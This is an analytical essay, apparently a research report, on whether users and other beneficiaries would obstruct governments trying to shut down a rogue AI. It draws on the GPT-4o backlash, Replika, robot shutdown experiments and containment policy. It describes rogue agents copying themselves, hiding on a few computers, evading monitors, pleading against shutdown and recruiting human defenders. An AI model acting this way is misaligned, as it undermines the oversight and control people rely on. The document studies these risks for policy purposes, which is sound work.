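Many campaigners wanted more than the return of GPT-4o. They made explicit demands in 27,560 posts, asking for access to the model in 42% of them and asking OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46%. In about 12%, they made broader claims about the rights and welfare of people or AI. They called for long-term preservation or independent use, for example by publishing the model's weights, in only 976 posts, or 3.5%. In a fifth of the posts, they objected to changes in how the model behaved, including safety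 measures. ChatGPT had begun passing some emotional conversations to a different model in September 2025, even when the user had selected GPT-4o.

Lai found that language about rights, consent or user choice appeared in 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of the others. Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced", the figure was 52%. Expressions of grief didn't rise in the same way. So few posts can't prove that coercion turned private sadness into a political argument, but that explanation is plausible. Someone who never cared about GPT-4o might still agree that a company should consult its customers. A government eradicating a rogue AI would always be forcing the change on the AI's users, so their defenders could make a similar appeal to people who had never used it.

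Naito argues that once users become attached to an AI, later safety changes become politically or commercially difficult. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o's history supports a modest version of this argument. Attachment helped delay its retirement by six months, but OpenAI still retired the model once most customers had moved on.

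### Replika and other AI companions

The closest case to a government safety measure involves Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion. About half of its users have romantic relationships with their companions. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject", and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let anyone who had joined before February return to the old version.

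Replika's users won a partial reversal in seven weeks, but the company that gave it to them earned money from their subscriptions. They didn't persuade the regulator, which fined the company €5 million in 2025.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 users and found that they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. In a second survey, 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each one on a 100-point scale. The average rating was 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet.

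Respondents to the second survey also rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be. Replika scored 74.9 and a favourite app scored 75.4, so people expected to be about equally annoyed by either loss, but to grieve more for Replika. Both surveys recruited from Replika fan communities, and the company's chief executive helped with the second, so the respondents were probably keener than most users. They were also predicting their feelings, which people don't always do accurately.

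The Reddit posts show how people reacted to a real change. De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts from January and February 2023. People wrote an average of 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the change, and 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day afterwards. The higher share of negative posts lasted for nearly a month. The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after an ordinary Replika update that June. However, only 3,784 people wrote these posts, and Replika had 2.5 million active users, according to the paper. Even if everyone who posted was an active user, they made up only about 0.15% of Replika's active users.

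In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same reaction elsewhere. They listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company closed or altered an AI companion, across 19 platforms. Safety rules, regulation or demands from outside bodies such as app stores prompted half of them. For 19 of these events, the researchers used software to search about seven million Reddit posts and comments for signs of distress, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as comparisons to account for wider trends.

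After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11%, though the true effect on suicidal thoughts could be zero. The increases were larger when a change took away something people relied on for the relationship, such as the companion itself or the ability to talk romantically. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations. The sample leans towards controversial changes because the researchers mostly included events that had already upset people. The software measured what people wrote in public, which may differ from their mental health.

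Users who are upset by a shutdown don't necessarily resist it, and these users rarely had the success that GPT-4o's users did in August. Character.AI, a popular site for talking to AI characters, announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats, after a 14-year-old user's suicide and heavy legal pressure. It went ahead with the ban, although many young users were upset. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks collected responses from 58 users. Many described the closure as a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Like darknet buyers, they looked for a replacement service, but they wanted to keep a particular character.

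A government that shut down a rogue AI people used as a companion would have to expect some grief, and perhaps a risk of suicide. Officials would therefore have a humane reason to prepare support before acting, and opponents could ask for delay on the same grounds. Companies offer few models to follow. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no platform had deliberately designed a way to end users' relationships with their chatbots.

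### Switching off a robot that objects

Psychologists have also run laboratory tests of whether people hesitate to switch off a machine that asks them not to. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues reported that people took about three times as long to switch off a pleading robot if it had earlier seemed intelligent and agreeable.

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Each of the 85 participants spent time with a small humanoid robot, which chatted like a person with half of them and behaved like a machine with the rest. The experimenter then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For about half the participants in each group, the robot begged them not to and said it was afraid of the dark.

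Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 (30%) left the robot on. The other 30 took roughly twice as long to switch it off as people who heard no objection. Some of those who refused said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will. With so few people, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 45%.

People hesitated longest when their robot had behaved like a machine and then objected, perhaps because the plea surprised them. If surprise caused much of the delay, the effect might weaken once people were used to machines that plead. The participants also had no reason to switch the robot off. Nobody had told them it was dangerous, and they lost nothing by leaving it on. An engineer ordered to shut down a rogue AI would be in a very different position.

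Each person in the experiment had spent a few minutes with the robot, which spoke from a script. A language model that had talked to somebody every day for a year could write a plea about their shared history, which might be much harder to ignore. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) says AI companions can do harm by making people feel protective of them, but it hypothesizes about the effects and doesn't measure them.

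### Campaigners for AI rights

A few people defend AI systems as a cause rather than a single product. The United Foundation of AI Rights, which a Texas businessman set up with his chatbot, campaigns to protect AIs from deletion. In August 2025, its leaders were three people and seven AIs. Earlier that month, admirers of Claude 3 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic model, held a mock funeral for it in San Francisco. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* says the funeral ended with a "necromantic resurrection ritual". Some of the mourners were probably at least partly joking.

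For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) went through accounts on Reddit and a few other sites and found people posting on behalf of chatbots that claimed to be sentient. The chatbots had taken on personas that often talked about spirals and recursion. According to Lopez, these personas persuade their users to promote certain interests, including "awakening" more personas like them. Most of the users had not become psychotic, and many of the cases seemed harmless.

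People spread the personas by sharing text that others can paste into their own chatbots. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, calls these texts "seeds" and "spores" and notes that the personas spread between models as well as between users. A persona could therefore outlive the model on which it first appeared. If officials eradicated a rogue AI, its admirers might recreate its persona on a lawful chatbot, which would comfort them without bringing back the dangerous system.

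Lopez's comparison with parasites implies that the personas are exploiting their users. A reader who commented on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested, more kindly, that the users may believe they are giving humanitarian aid to sentient beings in danger. A government could explain to manipulated users how the manipulation worked, but people who sincerely believed that an AI could suffer would see its eradication as a killing, however they came to believe it.

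Nobody knows how many such people there are. Lopez looked through "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts, which is not a count of confirmed cases. One person can run several accounts, some people may be role-playing, and others may never post in public. The total could easily be ten times higher or lower than the number of accounts Lopez saw. It would also include people who enjoy writing about spirals but would never go to a protest.

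### What the wider public thinks

Most Americans are wary of AI. In a Pew survey from June 2025, 50% said that its growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10% said it made them more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, published a poll in October 2025 in which 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

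These surveys came before the incidents of 2026, which may have made people warier of AI. They also asked about AI in general, and someone can support strict rules for the industry but still object when those rules take away a chatbot they talk to every night.

People can also sympathize with AI systems while supporting restrictions on them. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to non-human minds, 69% of American adults supported a ban on sentient AI, while 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI if it existed. Some people probably supported both. They may have thought that nobody should create sentient AI, but that anyone who did should treat it decently.

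GPT-4o's defenders might well have told a pollster that they distrusted AI companies. Their most common demand was for OpenAI to account for its decisions, so a survey could easily have counted them as supporters of regulation. But surveys would rarely have included them, because there were so few. If 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, a random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT users would contain about one such user.

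A poll counts each person once, however much they care. Suppose that in a city of a million adults, 640,000 favour restrictions on AI and 1,000 are devoted to one particular system. If one in 2,000 of the first group and half of the second write to a politician, the politician receives 320 letters in favour of restrictions and 500 against. The majority can still vote, but the letters make it look like the smaller side.

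A hostile majority could also keep some defenders quiet. About 13% of the #keep4o posts that made a demand objected to how people portrayed GPT-4o's users, for instance as addicted or delusional. People who feared being seen that way may have stayed out of the campaign. Defending a system that the government called a threat to the public would probably bring more shame. The people who did it openly might therefore be unusually committed, but also easier for politicians to dismiss.

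### A lawful owner and no public emergency

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o in a day because it still had the weights, the servers and subscribers who would pay for it. Replika's company was in a similar position. The campaigners knew whom to ask, and both companies could agree without giving up control of the system. A government that chose not to shut down a rogue AI would not have that control, and couldn't withdraw the system later by removing it from a menu.

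An owner can also retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company existed. Some users attached to a model might accept that compromise. A government committed to eradicating a rogue AI couldn't offer it, because it would have to delete the stored copies too.

No authority had declared any of these systems a public danger either, although GPT-4o did face serious accusations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged him. Other families sued in November, and Wu reports that an OpenAI employee that month publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it "dies soon". The largest wave of #keep4o posts came after this, so accusations of deadly harm didn't end the campaign.

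But those accusations concerned other users, and most of the campaigners had found GPT-4o helpful. They could think it was dangerous for a few vulnerable people and safe for themselves. A rogue AI that attacked hospitals or power supplies would threaten its admirers too. Some would probably abandon it, and others might refuse to believe the government, especially if the AI was still talking to them and denied the attacks.

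## How would human defenders make a rogue AI harder to eradicate?

Human defenders would probably make a rogue AI harder to eradicate by slowing the government down and keeping a few copies out of its reach. They could delay the order to act against the AI, challenge it in court, refuse to help carry it out, or hide the AI's files. GPT-4o's admirers won it another six months, but OpenAI still controlled the model during that time. A rogue AI could use a similar delay to copy itself.

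### Three classes of containment measure

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes, according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Measures against a rogue AI | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, at most closing one data centre | The AI's users and the data centre's other customers |
| 1 | Shutting down cloud regions, dividing or cutting networks, disabling robots | Businesses and internet users across a region or country |
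| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Nearly everyone, with food, water and medical care at risk |

Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities use a class of measure only when the incident causes roughly as much damage as the measure would. Under this rule, officials would authorise drastic measures more readily if they expected the country to cope, so Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power in advance. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a real Class 1 or Class 2 shutdown.

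Some measures could work without fresh approval each time. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit breakers for accidents, which may end once a connection is broken. But an AI that adapts to the response requires deliberate, escalating steps, each approved by more senior officials than the last. Each step would give the AI's defenders another decision to influence.

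### Slower authorisation

Officials who expect protests may ask for more evidence or another meeting before they act, and few rules would require them to act sooner. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, it is hard to show that an official has waited too long.

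Officials may also lack the legal power to act. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez (2026), examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven included binding requirements to stop anything. No American AI law gave anyone the power to halt a running system. Perez also had two language models sort 1,213 reported cases of harm from AI, and in about 80% of them nothing stopped the system. When the harm was economic or came from false information, legal authority was usually what was missing. That finding is less reliable, because the models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60% of cases. Still, AI systems that cause harm often keep running even when nobody campaigns for them.

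Two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario" (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Congress had not passed it by October. The bill places its duties on developers, and Perez notes that none of its measures covers the servers, chips or power supply. The bill would therefore help less once an AI was running on machines that its developer didn't control.

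Governments can still move quickly with powers designed for something else. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It objected that the government had shown no harm, but it obeyed, and the public model was available worldwide again on 1 July. Anthropic had released that model only three days before the order, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. The government also had a company to give the order to. The case is good evidence that officials can act within days against a new service with a lawful owner, but much weaker evidence that they could do the same against an old service without one.

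### Challenges in court and in the legislature

A rogue AI couldn't sue, but its customers, its front companies and the firms that host it could. In the closest precedent among Perez's cases, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. A company that served the rigs sued, and a judge blocked the suspension, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The judge objected that the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that exploded.

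The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the government in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction had covered only the original order. The lawsuit therefore delayed the government without taking away its power to act, and a lawsuit by a rogue AI's business customers might do the same.

A company that depends on somebody else's system can sometimes hold off a block for much longer. When LinkedIn tried to stop hiQ from collecting data from its pages, hiQ obtained a court order against the block. A court upheld LinkedIn's contractual restrictions more than five years after the dispute began. A business built on a rogue AI's tools would be in a similar position to hiQ, but hiQ was fighting another company, and a judge would probably give much more latitude to a security agency warning of an emergency.

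Courts can also speed up a shutdown. American judges have issued emergency orders against the unnamed operators of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), so a government might not have to identify a defendant first.

Legislators who helped reverse the kratom ban asked for better procedure without praising kratom, and a rogue AI's defenders in the legislature could do the same. They could also cite reasonable safeguards. California's S.B. 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital or payments firm that used a rogue AI could sincerely cite a clause like that, and the AI's other beneficiaries could support the argument.

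### Refusal to report or cooperate

Stopping an AI agent can require help from several companies at once. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different parties usually control them. If one company cuts an agent off from a tool, the agent may find another tool, and if a second company shuts down the agent's server, the program may restart elsewhere. Some of these companies would be earning money from the rogue AI. A hosting firm might be right to insist on a court order before disconnecting a customer, but the delay would still help the AI.

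Workers and customers can make a rogue AI harder to eradicate by withholding what they know about it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Workers and customers who benefit from a rogue AI have less reason than its victims to call the police.

There is no direct evidence of how beneficiaries of a rogue AI would behave, but arithmetic suggests that they would find it hard to keep a shared secret. Suppose 50 people know that a firm is a front for a rogue AI, and each has a 5% chance of telling the authorities in any month. The chance that at least one tells in the first month is about 92%. If loyalty or fear silences 40 of them, that chance falls to about 40%, but the chance that someone tells within three months is still about 79%. These figures are invented and apply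 only if people decide independently. In a close group, one person's silence might encourage others to stay silent too.

A single informant can reveal that a rogue AI exists, but can't identify copies they have never heard of. To remove the rest, the authorities would need every holder to cooperate, which would be hard to verify. When Everalbum, a photo app, trained a facial recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent, the Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete the model and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Perez points out that outsiders can't readily check whether a model is gone, because people can copy its weights quickly and further training can make a descendant hard to recognise. As a registered company, Everalbum risked prosecution for lying, but an anonymous admirer of a rogue AI would have no reason to make a sworn statement at all.

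### Restoring or sheltering copies

Someone with a copy of a rogue AI could keep it through a shutdown or run it again afterwards. They might want the income, miss the AI's company or believe that deleting it would kill it. Others might simply ignore an order to delete a file.

Even a few defenders could prevent eradication. Suppose 200 people have copies, and each is 99% likely to delete theirs when told to. On average, two copies would survive, and the chance that everyone complies is only about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Even if each person were 99.9% likely to comply, there would still be an 18% chance that at least one copy survived.

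The same few people would have much less effect on containment. A stored copy of the AI can't serve customers or hire staff. To operate widely again, it would need computing power, network access and money, all of which the authorities could restrict or watch. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the term "bounded" loss of control for incidents that can be contained, but only with difficulty and possibly at great cost. A rogue AI that survived only on a few helpers' machines might fit that description.

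This comparison assumes that the AI needs a lot of hardware. A very capable system might do serious damage from a few computers, and home computers will become more powerful while the copy sits in storage. Containment could also burden the public. Gruetzemacher observes that the surest way to neutralise a hidden AI is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, but thinks a government is unlikely to do this unless the damage has been enormous. A few people sheltering copies could therefore prolong restrictions on millions of others, who might eventually demand that the restrictions end.

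The government might keep a copy too. The AI Kill Switch Act would require preserving a model's weights and activity records when the government orders a stop. Both would be useful to investigators, but the AI would not be fully eradicated while the weights existed, and a sympathetic employee could leak them.

### When would officials act?

A simple rule helps to show how political pressure could change a decision. Suppose officials act when

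p × H > C + B

where p is the chance that the rogue AI causes a disaster if they leave it alone, H is the harm the disaster would do, C is the direct cost of acting, and B is the political cost. All the numbers here are illustrative.

If H is 100 and C is 3, officials who face no political cost act once p is above 3%. If beneficiaries create a political cost of 3, that threshold rises to 6%.

Suppose the best estimate is 5%. The expected harm is 5 and the direct cost of acting, C, is 3, so acting would be worthwhile for the public. Officials add B and count 6 in costs, so they do nothing. Beneficiaries change the decision only when the estimate is between 3% and 6%. Lost wages and broken software belong in C because they are real harms to people, while B covers only what officials lose. B could be negative if voters were likely to punish officials for inaction.

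Political cost raises the threshold proportionally more for measures with a low direct cost. If isolating one system has a direct cost of 1, a political cost of 3 raises the threshold from 1% to 4%. If cutting the power has a direct cost of 50, the same political cost raises the threshold from 50% to 53%. A constituency would therefore have the most influence over small measures, which a government would probably want to try first.

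People who shelter copies affect the calculation differently, by making eradication less likely to work. If eradication has a 50% chance of preventing the disaster, its expected benefit halves. With the original costs of 3 and 3, officials would then wait until p was above 12%.

Delay makes the AI harder to eradicate because its agents have time to multiply. If they double in number every month, a three-month delay turns 1,000 agents into 8,000. If the direct cost rose in proportion, from 3 to 24, the threshold would rise from 6% to 27%. Officials who waited while their estimate climbed from 5% to 15% would have much better evidence, but they would be 12 percentage points short of the threshold for acting instead of one.

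Eradication probably wouldn't get harder that fast, because closing one data centre can stop many agents at once. Growth might slow too, since somebody has to pay for each agent's computing power. But even if the agents doubled every three months instead of every month, a three-month delay would still leave twice as many to shut down.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars would be dust from untarred roads.

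A rogue AI that had just begun selling translations would have few defenders, but a government would also have little evidence against it to show the public. Two years later, the government might have evidence of hacking or fraud, but by then the service could have employees, investors and businesses that depend on it.

In the decision rule, both p and B would rise over time, and the outcome would depend on which rose faster. Suppose the direct cost stays at 3 while p rises from 2% to 10%. If the political cost rises from 0 to 3, officials hold back at first and act once p passes 6%. If it rises to 10, they need p to be above 13%, so they don't act at the start or the end.

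Collingridge was mostly concerned with side effects that nobody could have predicted, whereas the absence of anyone in control is a warning sign from the start. A government that knew a service was rogue wouldn't need to wait for it to harm someone before acting. But a rogue AI, unlike a car, might conceal the harm it does. Perez cites the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that a more capable AI may attempt only what it expects to get away with, so a fall in the number of incidents could mean that the danger had become less visible. An AI could get away with some attacks under existing monitoring. When Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, half escaped detection in all ten trials and only eight were caught every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

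### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have asked officials and analysts to act out a response to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions, starting in spring 2025, that used a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". In each two-hour discussion, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

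The groups had 11 to 14 members each, for a total of 50 people. Seventeen were current or former government principals and staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, but only one person in the third group did.

The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown and they didn't communicate.

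Participants wanted to know who was responsible before choosing a response, because an attack by China might call for military preparations against it, while a rogue AI would call for China's help. They also wanted ways to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, and better estimates of the economic and social effects of emergency measures. Many thought that a rogue AI that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible to stop with existing capabilities.

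Two of the four groups worried about public panic and considered how people might act against the AI on their own. Some participants thought that civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Smith and colleagues record no discussion of people defending the AI, hiding it or objecting to the loss of a service. The closest thing to an objection came in two exercises, when participants raised security and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into many kinds of product.

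The participants didn't mention beneficiaries, but this is weak evidence of how real people would behave. The scenario opened with deaths, and the AI had no customers, employees or admirers, so participants had no particular reason to think of them. The omission does suggest that experienced officials don't automatically consider beneficiaries when they plan for a rogue AI. It would be a much better test if the same agents had spent a year running popular services.

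One anecdote suggests that a slow shutdown could be enough for a rogue AI to defeat a government, even without human defenders. A participant in a different exercise, held in Washington and based on the AI 2027 scenario, later wrote that the players had unplugged an obviously rogue AI's servers around the world. Securing everything took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed that it would probably win. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's recollection of a game in which somebody had to decide how capable the AI was. Human helpers could plausibly give an AI a similar delay, or computers to hide on.

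### Would anyone defend an AI that had killed people?

An AI that had visibly killed people would probably lose most of its defenders at once. Customers who had saved a few dollars wouldn't want to be associated with it, front companies would fear much heavier charges, and politicians would compete to be seen shutting it down. In the decision rule, p would rise sharply and B might become negative. If every dangerous rogue AI revealed itself this way, beneficiaries would hardly make it harder to eradicate.

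But people have to know that the AI was responsible before they abandon it. In RAND's scenario, 26 people were dead and the participants still couldn't tell whether to blame China, terrorists or an AI. While the cause is unclear, defenders could honestly doubt the government's account, and even a week might be long enough for someone to move a copy of the AI.

The objection is also weaker when the rogue AI isn't a single system. One of Gruetzemacher's categories is a swarm of self-copying agents spread across cloud services and people's own devices. Each agent is fairly unsophisticated, but together they are hard to eradicate because they are numerous and adapt to avoid detection. Most might spend their time earning money to pay for computing, and some could do useful work for years. Their customers would see little resemblance between a helpful bookkeeping agent and one that had attacked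 a power station, even if both were copies of the same model.

Agents from the same developer don't always act alike. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were communicating without permission before the attack on Hugging Face, and Perez cites an independent investigation that found 700 of them joined the attack. Someone who had relied on one of the other 500 or so could truthfully have said that their agent took no part, but this would be poor evidence about what it might do next.

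Suppose a swarm contains 1,000 agents, of which 10 are dangerous, and inspectors can classify any agent correctly 95% of the time. They would probably catch nine or ten of the dangerous agents, so they might miss one, and they would also condemn about 50 harmless ones. About five out of six condemned agents would therefore be harmless, and each could have customers with a legitimate complaint. Shutting down all 1,000 would be safer, but it would treat every agent as if it were one of the most dangerous, which is what the judge in the drilling case objected to.

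## What could keep beneficiaries from blocking containment?

A government could reduce resistance to containment by giving a rogue AI's beneficiaries less to lose or less reason to side with it. It could encourage a lawful replacement, act before many people rely on the service, tell people about the harm it does, or help those who relied on it in good faith. Each measure would reduce the political difficulty of containment, which the decision rule takes into account, but any of them could go wrong. Some writers also argue that governments should let AIs trade lawfully, and that argument would give beneficiaries a better case against containment than self-interest.

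### A lawful replacement

Customers have little reason to defend a rogue AI if a lawful company offers much the same service. The best evidence comes from music and video, where legal streaming arrived while millions of people were still downloading illegally. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015) estimated in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* that people downloaded one fewer track without paying for every 47 songs they streamed on Spotify, and bought one fewer track for every 137. Those 137 streams earned the industry about 96 cents, compared with 82 cents for the lost sale, so its income hardly changed.

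The results for video are less encouraging. *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith, 2021) describes a randomised experiment in which a large telecoms company gave free film and TV channels for 45 days to households that had used the file-sharing system BitTorrent. These households watched 4.6% more television and cut their total internet downloads by 4.2%, but on average they were no less likely to use BitTorrent. Households whose tastes matched the films on offer were 18% less likely to use it. The researchers also estimated that the households would pay at most $3.25 a month for a catalogue as large as Netflix's in the United States, far less than Netflix charges.

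Piracy has also lasted in Europe, where legal services are easy to find. Wolters Kluwer's *EUIPO publishes report on Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* describes a decline in TV, music and film piracy between 2017 and 2020. Overall piracy then grew until the end of 2021 and levelled off at about 10.2 visits to pirate sites per internet user a month, according to *Trends in Digital Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (2024). Bornas (2026), in *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*, gives a more recent average of 9.2.

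TV accounted for 5.1 of the 10.2 monthly visits in 2023, and music for 0.6. These figures are only roughly comparable, because someone may visit a site once for an album but many times for a series. One music subscription covers nearly every song, but a viewer may need several subscriptions to follow a few TV series. TorrentFreak's *Europol Predicts Drop in Online Piracy (Updated)* notes that Europol has named this fragmentation as a cause of piracy. TorrentFreak's *EU Research Links Youth Unemployment and Income Inequality to More Piracy* reports less piracy where incomes are higher and more people know about the legal services.

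A rogue AI would be easier to compete with than a free pirate site, since it has to pay for its computing. But it could ignore taxes, licences and safety rules. Suppose a job takes £4 of computing. A lawful company spends another £2 on staff, licences and safety testing, then adds £1 in profit and 20% sales tax, so it charges £8.40. A rogue AI could charge £4.50 and still make money.

These invented figures leave out the extra costs a rogue AI would face. It might have to pay its human fronts for the risk they take, and it would lose money whenever the authorities seized a server or an account. If these costs added £2 to each job, the gap would shrink from £3.90 to £1.90. Many customers would pay that much more to deal with a company they could sue. A lawful company might also have a better model. But if the rogue AI stole its computing power, a lawful company probably couldn't match its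 price.

A government could subsidise the lawful service, but a subsidy only for the rogue AI's customers would look like a reward for lawbreaking. It would give a discount to firms that had saved money by using the rogue AI, but not to competitors that had paid full price for lawful software. Some people might sign up with the rogue AI just to qualify. A subsidy for everyone would avoid these problems but cost much more. Waiving safety tests for the lawful service would cost less than either subsidy, but it could create another dangerous system.

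A replacement service would do little for token holders or for people attached to that particular AI. People who worked for the AI would need other jobs, which a rival translation service might not provide.

### Acting before people rely on the service

Shutting down a rogue AI service in its first few weeks would hurt very few people. But the government would have little evidence by then, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests. If it acted against every suspicious new service, it would close many harmless ones.

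A temporary suspension would make those mistakes less harmful. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) distinguishes an off-switch, which pauses an AI and stores its weights and current state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. The paper compares the off-switch to quarantine and pre-trial detention, in which the state restricts a person's freedom before proving that they have harmed anyone. It concludes that American law would allow a suspension with regular safety reviews in almost every dangerous situation, even if the AI had legal rights. No court has tested this, and the argument is about the AI's rights, so customers might still sue over their own losses.

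If a customer saves $20 a month by using an AI service, a two-week suspension would cost that customer about $9. Permanent deletion would cost $1,200 if the service would otherwise have lasted five years, so about 130 mistaken suspensions would cost customers as much as one mistaken deletion.

The real difference would be smaller for a business that couldn't fill its orders during the suspension, because some of its own customers might never come back. A suspension also works only on the copies the authorities have found. If a rogue AI saw that the government was suspending similar services, it could move its other copies or stop selling anything for a while. Early action would therefore be much more useful against a service that runs in a few known places than against a swarm.

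### Telling people about the harm

People might stop defending a service once they learned what it was doing to them or to others. The 911 S5 network, which the United States and its partners dismantled in May 2024, is a useful case because it gave people something they wanted while secretly using their computers.

911 S5 offered free VPNs under names such as MaskVPN and DewVPN. Krebs on Security (2024) explains that the apps largely worked as advertised, but also turned each user's computer into a relay for other people's internet traffic. Criminals paid to use these relays so that their activity appeared to come from an ordinary home. Other victims got the software with pirated programs.

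The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* links the network to more than 19 million internet addresses. The network probably included fewer computers than that, since a home connection's address can change many times. The department traced 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims to the network, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion. The alleged operator, YunHe Wang, received about $99 million from selling access.

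Neither account mentions users defending the VPN apps, and none of the readers who commented under the Krebs article defended them. An FBI official said that Americans whose connections the criminals had used were unaware of it. These people seemed to benefit, since they got a free VPN, but they were also victims whose home addresses could turn up in a fraud investigation. The FBI published a page to help people check for the apps and remove them.

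The silence is weak evidence that disclosure changed anyone's mind. Free VPNs are easy to replace, so users had little to lose, and the authorities seized the network at about the time they announced the harm. The criminals who paid for access had more to lose, but they could hardly complain in public. Readers of a security blog are also more likely than most people to distrust a free VPN.

Disclosure would probably work best when people could check the harm themselves, as the VPN users could by looking for an app on their computers. A rogue AI's customers might react the same way if they found that a translation app had stored a copy of the AI on their phones. A warning that the AI might attack a power station in another country would be harder to check and easier to dismiss, especially if the government kept its evidence secret.

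People's trust in officials would also make a large difference. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that a service is dangerous, and the government then warns against it. If the customer expects officials to warn about 90% of dangerous services and 5% of safe ones, their estimate should rise to about 67%. If they instead expect officials to warn about 50% of safe services, and still 90% of dangerous ones, it should rise to only about 17%. A government that had mistakenly suspended many harmless services would lead more people to expect false warnings.

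Even people who accept a warning may doubt the instructions that come with it. One of the Krebs readers asked why the FBI advised people to use the malware's own uninstaller. A rogue AI that was still running could encourage such doubts and answer each customer's questions personally. The authorities could counter this by letting independent experts examine the evidence and cutting the AI off from its customers before the announcement. The announcement might also make customers suspicious of whatever service appeared next, as the Hansa operation seems to have done.

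### Helping people who relied on it in good faith

Some people, such as a bookkeeper who thought a front company was an ordinary employer, would lose money or records through no fault of their own. Lawful Megaupload users similarly lost access to their own files. A government could remove some of the most sympathetic reasons for opposing a shutdown by returning customers' data, paying overdue wages and helping businesses find another supplier.

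The help could cost much less than containment. In the earlier illustration, a rogue AI paid 200 people a total of $40,000 a month, so three months' pay for all of them would cost $120,000. The authorities might be able to take this money from the AI's accounts. They could also copy customers' records from its seized servers without running the AI again.

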